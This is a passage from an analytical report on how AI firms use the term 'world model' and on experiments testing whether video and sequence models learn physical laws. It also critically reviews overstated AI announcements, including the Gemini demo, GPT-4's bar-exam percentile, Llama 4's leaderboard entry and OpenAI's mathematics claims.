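| World Labs' RTFM, an interactive video model | Spatial intelligence (the company as a whole) | Renderer |
| Models that control robots | Behaviour model | Planner |
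| Language models | "Proxy" world model | Not placed |

The two companies protect their products through their definitions of the term. Hawke defines it narrowly enough to exclude a competitor, while World Labs includes nearly everybody and then ranks the functions, with its own direction at the centre.

Marble counts as a simulator only on a generous reading of World Labs' own definition. It turns text, images or video into a three-dimensional scene made of Gaussian splats, which are small coloured blobs that together look right from many angles. It also produces a collision mesh, a surface that a physics engine uses to locate solid objects. The physics engine, a separate and older kind of program, then works out what falls or bounces. World Labs first defines a simulator as producing a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation, and Marble can meet that through its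 geometry. A few lines later in the same essay, World Labs requires sound geometry, physics *and* dynamics, but a scene without motion has no dynamics. It also defines state as including every velocity and property, while a mesh records only shape and position.

In reinforcement learning, actions come from a controller that uses the world model but is not part of it. World Labs presents its scheme as a return to that tradition, yet it counts a planner that goes straight from camera images to motor commands as a kind of world model. Hawke avoids this problem by putting robot controllers in a class of their own, but he credits Ha and Schmidhuber with coining the term "world model", which researchers were already using in 1990.

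Despite their marketing, the essays contain two good tests. Hawke asks whether a system predicts what a given action would change, and World Labs asks what the system outputs. Suppose a company wants to train a warehouse robot. A Marble scene could give the robot's software the positions of the shelves, but it couldn't predict what happens to a box when the robot pushes it unless somebody adds a physics engine and the weight of the box. Genie 3 might show the box sliding, convincingly or not, but it would output only pictures, and another program would have to recover the positions from them. The buyer should ask both questions, because the answers can't be learned from either system's name.

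World Labs is also franker than it had to be. It classifies one of its own systems as a renderer, and warns that generated geometry can look correct and still contain surfaces that pass through each other, which produces nonsensical physics. It also points out that almost all the impressive robot videos of the past two years came from tightly controlled laboratories. But after several pages of careful distinctions, World Labs returns to the everyday meaning of the term in the essay's last line, promising that such models will at last let machines "understand, imagine, reason and interact" with physical reality.

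### Warnings from inside

Li herself called "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". LeCun told a podcast that it was "quickly becoming a buzzword", according to the Associated Press, and defined it as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". That definition excludes a lot, including Sora and, on the descriptions above, Marble. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, forecast that every company would adopt the label. All three know the field and had no obvious reason to undermine a term that was helping them. But a founder who warns about imitators also suggests that their own work is genuine, so the warning hurts them less than it seems to.

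Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had less at stake. In Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he responds to LeCun's promotion of world models by pointing out that AI has used them since the 1950s. He finds the proposal about as novel as suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics. He is right about the idea but a little unfair to the recent work, because researchers in the 1950s could not learn such a model from raw video.

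Russell's second, more serious objection is that planning with a single uniform model of the world soon becomes intractable. His example is a holiday planned as an exact sequence of 800 million muscle movements. People avoid this by planning at many levels, from booking a flight down to moving a finger. A company could therefore have an excellent model of how objects move and still be far from building a robot that can run an errand. LeCun prefers abstract predictions partly because of this difficulty, but a seller who offers only a realistic simulation has not addressed it.

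### What the buyers paid for

Brown University's (2026) report on a lecture by LeCun described AMI's billion dollars as a sign that investors were coming to share his view that language models are a dead end. The same reasoning would imply that most investors disagree with him, because he had just told the audience that "hundreds of billions" depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence. Nvidia, which invested in AMI, sells chips to companies on both sides and could profit whichever is right.

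LeCun himself is a better explanation for AMI's price. Smith (2025) reported in December that he was already in talks at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, less than a month after he announced that he was leaving Meta and before the company had launched. The March deal was at the same valuation. A company that young had little technology to inspect, so investors must have been paying mainly for LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and for the researchers he could attract. World models were part of his pitch from the start, so their appeal to investors cannot be completely separated from his. But he probably could have raised the money if he had called the technology something else.

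AMD's reasons are easier to see because it published them. *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the announcement emphasized a team of researchers who will help AMD design hardware and software around the needs of new models. Li became AMD's chief scientist, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. World Labs already used AMD's processors, and in *Investing in World Labs* AMD described joint work on making the models run well on them. *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) interprets the purchase as narrowing Nvidia's lead a little. With that strategy, AMD could want World Labs even if Marble never became a full simulator. The $8.2 billion price is also weak evidence of what the technology would sell for on an open market, because Su was, by Li's description, a friend and an early investor in the company.

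The hope of useful robots probably mattered to every buyer, and it is the part of the case for buying that later events could most easily undermine. Shao's story about OpenAI appeared on 13 November, the day the World Labs deal closed. If general-purpose models prove good enough to run robots, specialised world models will have a smaller market than their investors expected, although the general-purpose models might still need simulators to train in.

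So the label probably added little to the two largest prices. It may have mattered more for companies like Overworld, which have no famous founder and need a quick way to tell investors what kind of business they are. A handful of deals is too little evidence to settle that, and studies of AI labels across whole markets are better suited to the question. The label's effect on readers is clearer. Oreskovic's article on the AMD deal explains world models as an attempt to create AI that understands how objects move, such as how a ball bounces. World Labs' own account of Marble, published that June, describes a generator of scenes. A physics engine calculates how a ball bounces in those scenes.

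## Whether systems sold as world models model the world

Since "world model" has several meanings, no single experiment can show whether a system has one. Researchers have tested narrower claims, such as whether a network that predicts video has learned the laws of motion, or whether one that gives directions has learned a consistent map. Many systems predict almost perfectly in conditions like those they trained on but fail, sometimes absurdly, when the conditions change. However, video models have improved a great deal since 2024, and some of the best-known criticisms are of systems no longer in use.

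### Balls that change direction

OpenAI's forecast that larger video models would lead to simulators of the physical world is hard to test on real footage, which is too messy to measure. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested it on simple simulated videos of coloured balls that roll at a constant speed, collide, or fall in a curve. They trained video generators, built on the same design as Sora, to continue a video from its first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast a ball is moving.

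When the ball's speed and size lay within the range of the training videos, the networks did almost perfectly. After three million videos, a large network's average speed error for rolling balls was 0.012, compared with 0.010 when the correct videos were measured the same way. For balls outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized network had an error of 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million. The ball's new position is just its old position plus speed times elapsed time, and a network that had learned this rule would handle any speed.

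Results were better for new combinations of familiar things. In a more complicated set of videos, a red ball fell among four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten combinations out of the training data. People judged 67% of the videos of these ten combinations physically implausible when they came from a network trained on six of the others, and 10% when they came from one trained on all 60. The second network also had ten times as many training videos, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

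The mistakes suggest that the networks were imitating the closest training example. One network was trained on videos of fast balls rolling in both directions. Given a slow ball rolling to the right, it sometimes generated a video in which the ball reversed direction after a few frames. Another was trained on videos in which every ball was red and every square was blue. Given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square, and it made the same kind of swap in all 1,400 test cases.

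But the failures were worst outside the range of the training data. When Kang and colleagues left a gap in the middle of the range of collision speeds, the network predicted collisions within the gap well. The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds* quotes Kang as saying that an "overfitted world model" is possible where the data cover a specific scenario well enough. Such a model might be enough for a company that simulates one warehouse.

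The Decoder's headline goes further than the experiment, which did not include Sora or any other commercial system. Kang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on cartoon shapes. Commercial models are trained on far more varied motion, so many more situations could be familiar to them even if they haven't learned any physical law. The experiment shows that scale doesn't necessarily lead a model to learn physical laws, but it doesn't show how a much larger model from 2026 would handle a slow ball.

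### Pixels and objects

The podcast host David Friedberg claimed that Sora had "learned physics, on its own". Marcus, in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, replied that Sora was at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, not to how it works. A physics engine keeps a list of objects and their positions, calculates how they change, and only then draws the picture, so a ball that rolls behind a sofa stays on the list. A video generator has no such list and has to infer from earlier images that the ball should come out on the other side. Marcus pointed to clips in which chairs floated, people vanished, and a basketball passed through the rim and exploded, and wrote that whenever physics and image prediction conflict, the output follows image prediction.

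Marcus was right that the two kinds of program work differently, and his examples showed that the first Sora couldn't reliably keep track of objects. But his conclusion that "no actual physics is ever modeled" was too strong. It is a claim about Sora's internal workings, which people outside OpenAI could not examine, and a network that makes such mistakes may still represent objects, only badly. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, yet its internal activity represented the board.

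### Predicted videos and filmed experiments

A more objective test compares generated videos with what really happened. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, gives a video model the start of a recording (up to three seconds, or a single frame if the model accepts only one), usually with a written description of the scene. The model then generates the next five seconds.

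A program compares the generated video with a real one and scores where, when and how much things move. For location, it marks every pixel where something moved and divides the area marked in both videos by the area marked in either. If a real ball crosses 100 pixels and the generated ball crosses 100, of which 50 are the same, the score is 50/150, or one third. Real events don't repeat exactly, so Motamed and colleagues filmed each one twice. Two real takes scored only 0.678 on this measure. The overall score is scaled to allow for this natural variation, so 100 means that a generated video is as close to the film as a second take would be.

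Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight systems, at 29.5. Runway's Gen 3 scored 22.8, and Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick out the generated video from each pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, and guessing would give 50%. In one Runway video, a burning match goes into a glass of water and a candle appears from nowhere and catches light, although each frame looks fine on its own.

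Sora's result alone shows that a realistic video can be physically wrong. Motamed and colleagues also say that realism and physical understanding are "unrelated", but eight systems can't establish that, since even a correlation of 0.7 would barely have been statistically significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots and moving the camera when told not to, which is a fault in a simulator but not exactly a mistake about physics. There is also no human baseline, and someone who knows that the dominoes will stop at the duck would still score badly if asked to draw the right pixels.

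Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the Physics-IQ benchmark, with two of its creators as advisers. They judged the written descriptions unclear or wrong for 69 of the 198 test videos. The description of a tennis ball rolling towards a duck, for instance, did not indicate the ball's speed. In 59 videos, the program scored movement unrelated to the experiment. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to state the set-up without revealing the outcome. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt said so.

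They then tested six newer systems on the corrected benchmark, where 100 still means as close as a second take.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N (Nvidia) | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

Cosmos, the one system in the benchmark that its maker calls a world model, came fourth, behind three systems described as video generators. This casts some doubt on the label, although Cosmos is meant for developing robots and cars, and the benchmark doesn't test how well it predicts the effects of a robot's actions.

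The revised scores are not comparable with those of 2025. On the original scale and with the original descriptions, Wan 2.2 scored 35.4, against 22.8 for the best single-frame system in the first test. Systems have improved, but even the best ones still produce videos that differ much more from the films than a second take does.

Rädsch and colleagues scored Sora 2 at 42.8 on the original scale in October 2025, soon after its release, and at 12.7 in April 2026, with the same descriptions. They don't know why the score fell, but some of the loss came from unwanted camera movement, since descriptions that asked more explicitly for a fixed camera raised the April score to 25.3. The October figure is from a single run, but the gap is too large to be chance. OpenAI used Physics-IQ when it presented Sora 2, but a score measured at launch was a poor guide to the product customers were using six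 months later.

### Veo 3 and tasks nobody trained it for

The best evidence in favour of video models comes from Google DeepMind, which makes Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on tasks outside its training, such as outlining the objects in a photograph, completing a symmetrical pattern or moving a red dot through a maze. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction for each task, and generated 18,384 videos in total. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released months earlier.

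Success within ten attempts is a generous measure. A system with a 14% chance of solving any given maze on each independent attempt would succeed within ten attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78). Such a system is usable by someone who can check the answers, but not by a robot that has to move on the first try. Veo 3 also did worse than chance on visual puzzles that required reflecting or rotating a shape. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), a separate test, also found some potential in Veo 3, but the model failed when the target was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

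The evidence about physics is weaker than the evidence about mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues write that Veo 3 shows a grasp of physics by modelling flammability, buoyancy and air resistance, but they base this on twelve videos for each task, which they judged themselves. They left physics out of their numerical tests because it was "well addressed by recent benchmarks". They cite Physics-IQ, a benchmark that three of them had helped to create, but didn't run Veo 3 on it. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts before the video model receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues say the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They did check that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone.

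Even with these caveats, Veo 3 is a large improvement over Veo 2, and its broad range of abilities it wasn't trained for is hard to explain as copying the nearest training example. In some tests, it also kept a scene consistent while the camera moved away and back. Marcus's claim that Sora "absolutely fails" at keeping objects in existence was fair for many 2024 clips, but it no longer describes the best video models.

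### Taxi routes without a consistent map

Text and games allow stricter tests than video because researchers can specify the world exactly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street between them. They worked out routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, wrote each route as a list of compass directions, and trained networks like GPT-2 to predict the next direction. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from that network's activity 91% of the time.

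Legal moves are weak evidence that a program models the board. In one simple game, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are almost never full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore asked whether the networks treated equivalent situations alike. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, a network should accept the same continuations for both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by a network's routes, and had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting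 map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

To see whether this mattered, they forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue. The table shows the share of journeys that were still valid.

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
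|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Detours hardly affected the network trained on random walks, yet the strange map in Vafa and colleagues' paper came from this network. So an odd-looking map doesn't always mean that a network's directions will fail when there is a detour. The training data seem to explain the detour results better than the maps do. Shortest routes rarely show what to do after a wrong turn, just as recordings of a robot that only walks right don't show what happens when it steps left.

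The same pattern appeared in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on computer-generated games passed the new tests, but the version trained on championship games failed them and broke down when the testers forced unusual moves.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer, but scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. That score is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old, and it would be unwise to assume a similar weakness in systems that prove research-level theorems. The test is still useful, since it needs only a system's outputs and a puzzle with known rules.

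### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force behind them. The network was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, given only as lists of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

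They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, supplying 1% of the correct answers for our solar system. If the network already tracked something like masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough, but it predicted the forces poorly. They repeated this on a larger scale and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all of them nonsense, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model given the masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law each time.

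The comparison is a little unfair because a planet's own mass cancels out of its motion around a much heavier sun. A list of the planet's positions therefore contains almost no information about its mass, and even a perfect physicist would struggle to calculate the force from the list alone. But that can't explain why three of the five laws left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

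Experiments with Othello suggest that the networks instead learn enough about a system to make the predictions they were trained on. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, the board was often wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves. This fits the shortcuts that earlier researchers found in Othello-GPT, though it doesn't refute their evidence that changing the network's internal board changes the moves it predicts. It is still unclear why gravity failed to emerge, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates this question.

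### Why good predictions can come from a wrong model

A false rule can fit the training data as well as the true one, and the two give different predictions only when something new happens. An ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's present orbit predicts its position as long as the engine stays off. Once the engine fires, the old ellipse is useless, while Newton's law gives the new orbit. Buyers mostly want a simulator for such cases, because a simulation of what normally happens adds little to a recording.

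Average accuracy can also hide errors that build up. In most tests of prediction, the model starts from real observations, but a planner has to feed the model's own predictions back into it. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and one error ruins the rest, a 100-step forecast is right about 37% of the time. Yu and colleagues warn that many world models look strong when they start from real observations but do much worse on their own output.

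Conversely, a model can get many details wrong, like the leaves in LeCun's example, and still be good for a particular purpose. Reinforcement learning researchers established years ago that accuracy in predicting the next step is often a poor guide to how well a program acts. A low score on Physics-IQ therefore doesn't rule out a useful world model.

### Robots

The most relevant evidence for a system sold for robotics is whether robots that rely on it succeed in the real world, and some have. DayDreamer (2022) taught a four-legged robot to walk by letting its controller practise inside a model learned from the robot's own experience. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a successor to the model that LeCun promoted as an alternative to Sora, predicts abstract summaries rather than pixels. Using a version of it that takes actions as input, a planning program made robot arms pick up and place objects in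 laboratories that were not in the model's training data.

Generated video has also helped train robots. DreamGen, another 2025 project, adapted a video generator to one robot, generated videos of that robot doing new tasks, and used another program to infer the movements that would produce them. A robot trained on the results could do things that nobody had demonstrated on it. This is useful even if the generator has learned no laws of physics, because the videos only have to be right often enough for the training to work.

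These achievements make it hard to dismiss learned simulators as a marketing idea, but they mostly concern short laboratory tasks and don't show that the same model would be accurate for a wet floor or a much heavier box. Yu and colleagues complain that papers on robot world models often report video quality and then suggest that the model is useful for control, which is a separate claim. They recommend more direct evidence. For example, a developer can run several controllers in the model and on the real robot, and check that they rank in the same order. A simulator that makes every controller look 20% better than it is would pass that check and still be a good way to choose between them, but a company that quoted the simulated success rates as forecasts would be misleading its customers.

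## Staged demonstrations, benchmark claims and announced discoveries

A company can mislead people with a real result by editing a demonstration, comparing a score with that of a weak group, publishing the best of many attempts, or presenting an old discovery as new. From 2023 to 2025, Google, OpenAI and Meta between them did all four. In 2026 AI companies announced genuine mathematical discoveries, and most of the arguments shifted to who deserved credit and how important the discoveries were.

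### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, with a six-minute video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In the video, a person draws on paper, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, while a voice comments immediately, as if watching. When the person colours a drawing of a duck blue, the voice says blue is an unusual colour for a duck.

Google made its video of a spoken conversation with Gemini by giving the model still images from the footage and typing the questions. The company confirmed this to Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson the day after releasing the video. It had also published the actual prompts in a blog post, *How it's Made* (2023). In the video, the person silently makes three gestures and Gemini's voice guesses that this is a game of rock, paper, scissors. In the blog post, Gemini receives pictures of all three gestures together,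 a typed question about what the person is doing, and a hint that it's a game.

Google had disclosed in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Someone who read that would expect Gemini to be slower and wordier than in the video, but would still think it could follow live video and speech. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, responded to criticism by saying that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like". That would have been a good defence if Google had put those words on the screen.

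By the end of 2024 both Google and OpenAI had released assistants that could talk about live video, so Google's film was a decent forecast of a product about a year away. But it gave a false picture of Gemini in December 2023, and a developer who planned an app around it would have been badly disappointed.

### GPT-4's bar exam and the choice of comparison

Google's written announcement had a less obvious problem, which was that it compared scores obtained by different methods. It reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest version, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and was the first model to beat human experts, who scored 89.8%. It gave GPT-4's score as 86.4%. But Gemini had written out 32 reasoned attempts at each question and given the most common answer if enough of them agreed, while GPT-4 had answered once. Google's technical report gave both systems'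 scores under both methods. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 attempts and trailed by 83.7% to 86.4% with one.

Microsoft and Alibaba had likewise chosen the more flattering of two measures for their reading scores in 2018. Reporting a percentile involves choosing a group of people to compare against. The percentile is the share of that group that scored lower, so the same score can have a different percentile in another group.

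In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, well above the pass mark in every state that uses it. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the 90th percentile figure roughly matched the results of February sittings in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The paper also estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups.

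| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written part |
|---|---|---|
| February sittings in Illinois | about 90th | |
| A recent July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

A made-up example shows how GPT-4's score of 298 on the bar exam can produce different percentiles. Suppose 100 people take the exam in February, 80 of them repeating it, and 78 of the repeaters and 12 of the 20 first-time takers score below 298. GPT-4 is then at the 90th percentile of the whole group but the 60th percentile of first-time takers.

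In a group of 100 people taking the bar exam for the first time, 62 score below GPT-4's 298. If 27 of the 100 fail, all 27 are among those 62, because 298 is above the pass mark. That leaves 73 people who passed, 35 of whom (about 48%) scored lower than GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore average among people about to become lawyers, and well below average on the written part, which is closer to what lawyers do.

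Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the written one. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues reported almost the same total in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), but they had graded the written answers themselves, outside the official process. Two of them worked for Casetext, which sold legal software built on GPT-4. OpenAI left the top-10% claim on its launch page.

The result was still impressive. GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, had scored 213, a failing score everywhere. "GPT-4 passes the bar exam" was true and would have been a strong enough headline without a percentile.

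### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

LMArena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. From the votes it computes a rating R for each model, such that the chance of model A beating model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their matchups. Companies advertise their positions on this leaderboard because the voters are ordinary users and there is no answer key to leak.

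On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, second only to Google's best model. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it tended to write long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version was different, and when LMArena added it a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

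LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version of Llama 4 to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the contests to show what voters had liked, and changed their rules. Meta replied that it experimented with "all types of custom variants". It also denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it hadn't completely hidden the substitution. But the model it announced for download was a different version, and developers could not get the one with the high score.

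Later that month a larger study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. A few large companies could do this and publish only the result they liked. Some of the resulting gain is luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and their measured ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, their ratings came out 17 points apart. In their simulations, which allowed for real differences between versions, choosing the best of ten could add about 100 points.

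LMArena disputed the study's simulations. It said that private testing helps companies find the version people prefer, and that listing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. It has a point, because if a company tests ten versions and releases the best, users get a better model and part of the higher rating is deserved. New votes will also gradually remove the part due to luck. Neither benefit applies when a company releases a different version from the one it tested, as Meta did. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

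### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

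GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't personally know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the result, conceded that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, but argued that this was still valuable because searching the mathematical literature is hard. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

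Bubeck was right that finding existing proofs is valuable. An answer can sit for decades in a paper with a different title, notation and language, where few people could find it. OpenAI could have fairly announced a search tool that closed ten entries on Bloom's list. Calling the problems "unsolved" implied that the program had produced new proofs, and OpenAI's staff could have avoided that mistake by asking Bloom.

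Seven months later, an OpenAI model did produce an original proof. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, so that for any exponent above 1, it eventually stays below n raised to that exponent. In May 2026 the model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large arrangements of points in which the number of such pairs exceeds n raised to a fixed exponent above 1. Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom and the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers, verified the proof, rewrote it for human readers and compared it with the earlier work it used, a comparison that OpenAI had skipped in October.

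### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

The next big announcement began a fight over credit. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (thickness) and f any external force on it. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with its velocity becoming infinite after a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

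On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a blowup. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, complained that the company had told reporters on a call before mathematicians could read anything. OpenAI then released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working at once finished in 88 hours.

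The theorem is about fluids with a smooth outside force, f. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) therefore does not count it as the Millennium Problem, and describes the forced version as much easier and less interesting. It is easier because the mathematician may design the force. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of later OpenAI results, explains that in a related problem one can choose a flow first and define f as whatever makes the equation balance, though proving that such a force is well behaved still takes work. The Clay Institute's official description does allow a smooth force in the versions of the problem that ask for a breakdown. OpenAI could therefore point to the official wording, while most experts cared about the version without a force, f = 0. Someone who read only the headlines would not have known that there were two versions. In November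 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for f = 0, though he hasn't yet released its numerical part.

Alpöge was already involved in the September dispute. He and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had spent about a year working privately on blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, using several companies' models. Buckmaster announced their result the night before OpenAI announced its own. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof".

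OpenAI's own account allows for some influence, since the company said it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Even a vague rumour is useful, because it indicates that a problem is worth assigning ten thousand agents to now. Whether OpenAI also knew the method depends on private conversations that the participants describe differently. Both teams took their general approach from earlier work on forced fluids by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which few news stories explained.

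Buckmaster didn't question what the machines could do. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him calling the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### What a proof checker checks

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem written in the Lean file is true, barring a fault in Lean itself. Someone still has to check that this is the theorem that was announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A programmer might write that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. That statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

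People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the programmer accidentally allowed only exponents divisible by 4, the statement would be true and Lean would accept a proof. But Fermat could prove that case in the seventeenth century, and nobody proved the full theorem until the 1990s.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which an internal model had produced in attempts at about 4,000 problems. Xena found that the Lean code accompanying about 38 of 290 theorems didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean file proves only a corollary of the conjecture, which is impressive but a much weaker result. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, but readers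 who see "with Lean code" may conclude that a computer has checked the main theorem. Three manuscripts without Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI retracted them.

OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts in its release, which implies a success rate of very roughly one in ten. It grouped the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 families of results. Meta did not publish the number of attempts behind its 27 versions.

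The proof about Yang–Mills theory, which OpenAI announced on 26 October, is the clearest example of how a formal theorem can differ from the announced one. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI had asked outside experts to oversee how it released the results, and five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed this one. They mainly compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones.

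*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's finding that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. So the announcement was right, although the evidence first offered for it was insufficient. The result solves half of a Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

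Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it would accept a correct proof that used an uncredited idea from a 1980s paper, or one whose author had copied every line. A proof checker would likewise have accepted the ten Erdős solutions of October 2025, whatever their source.

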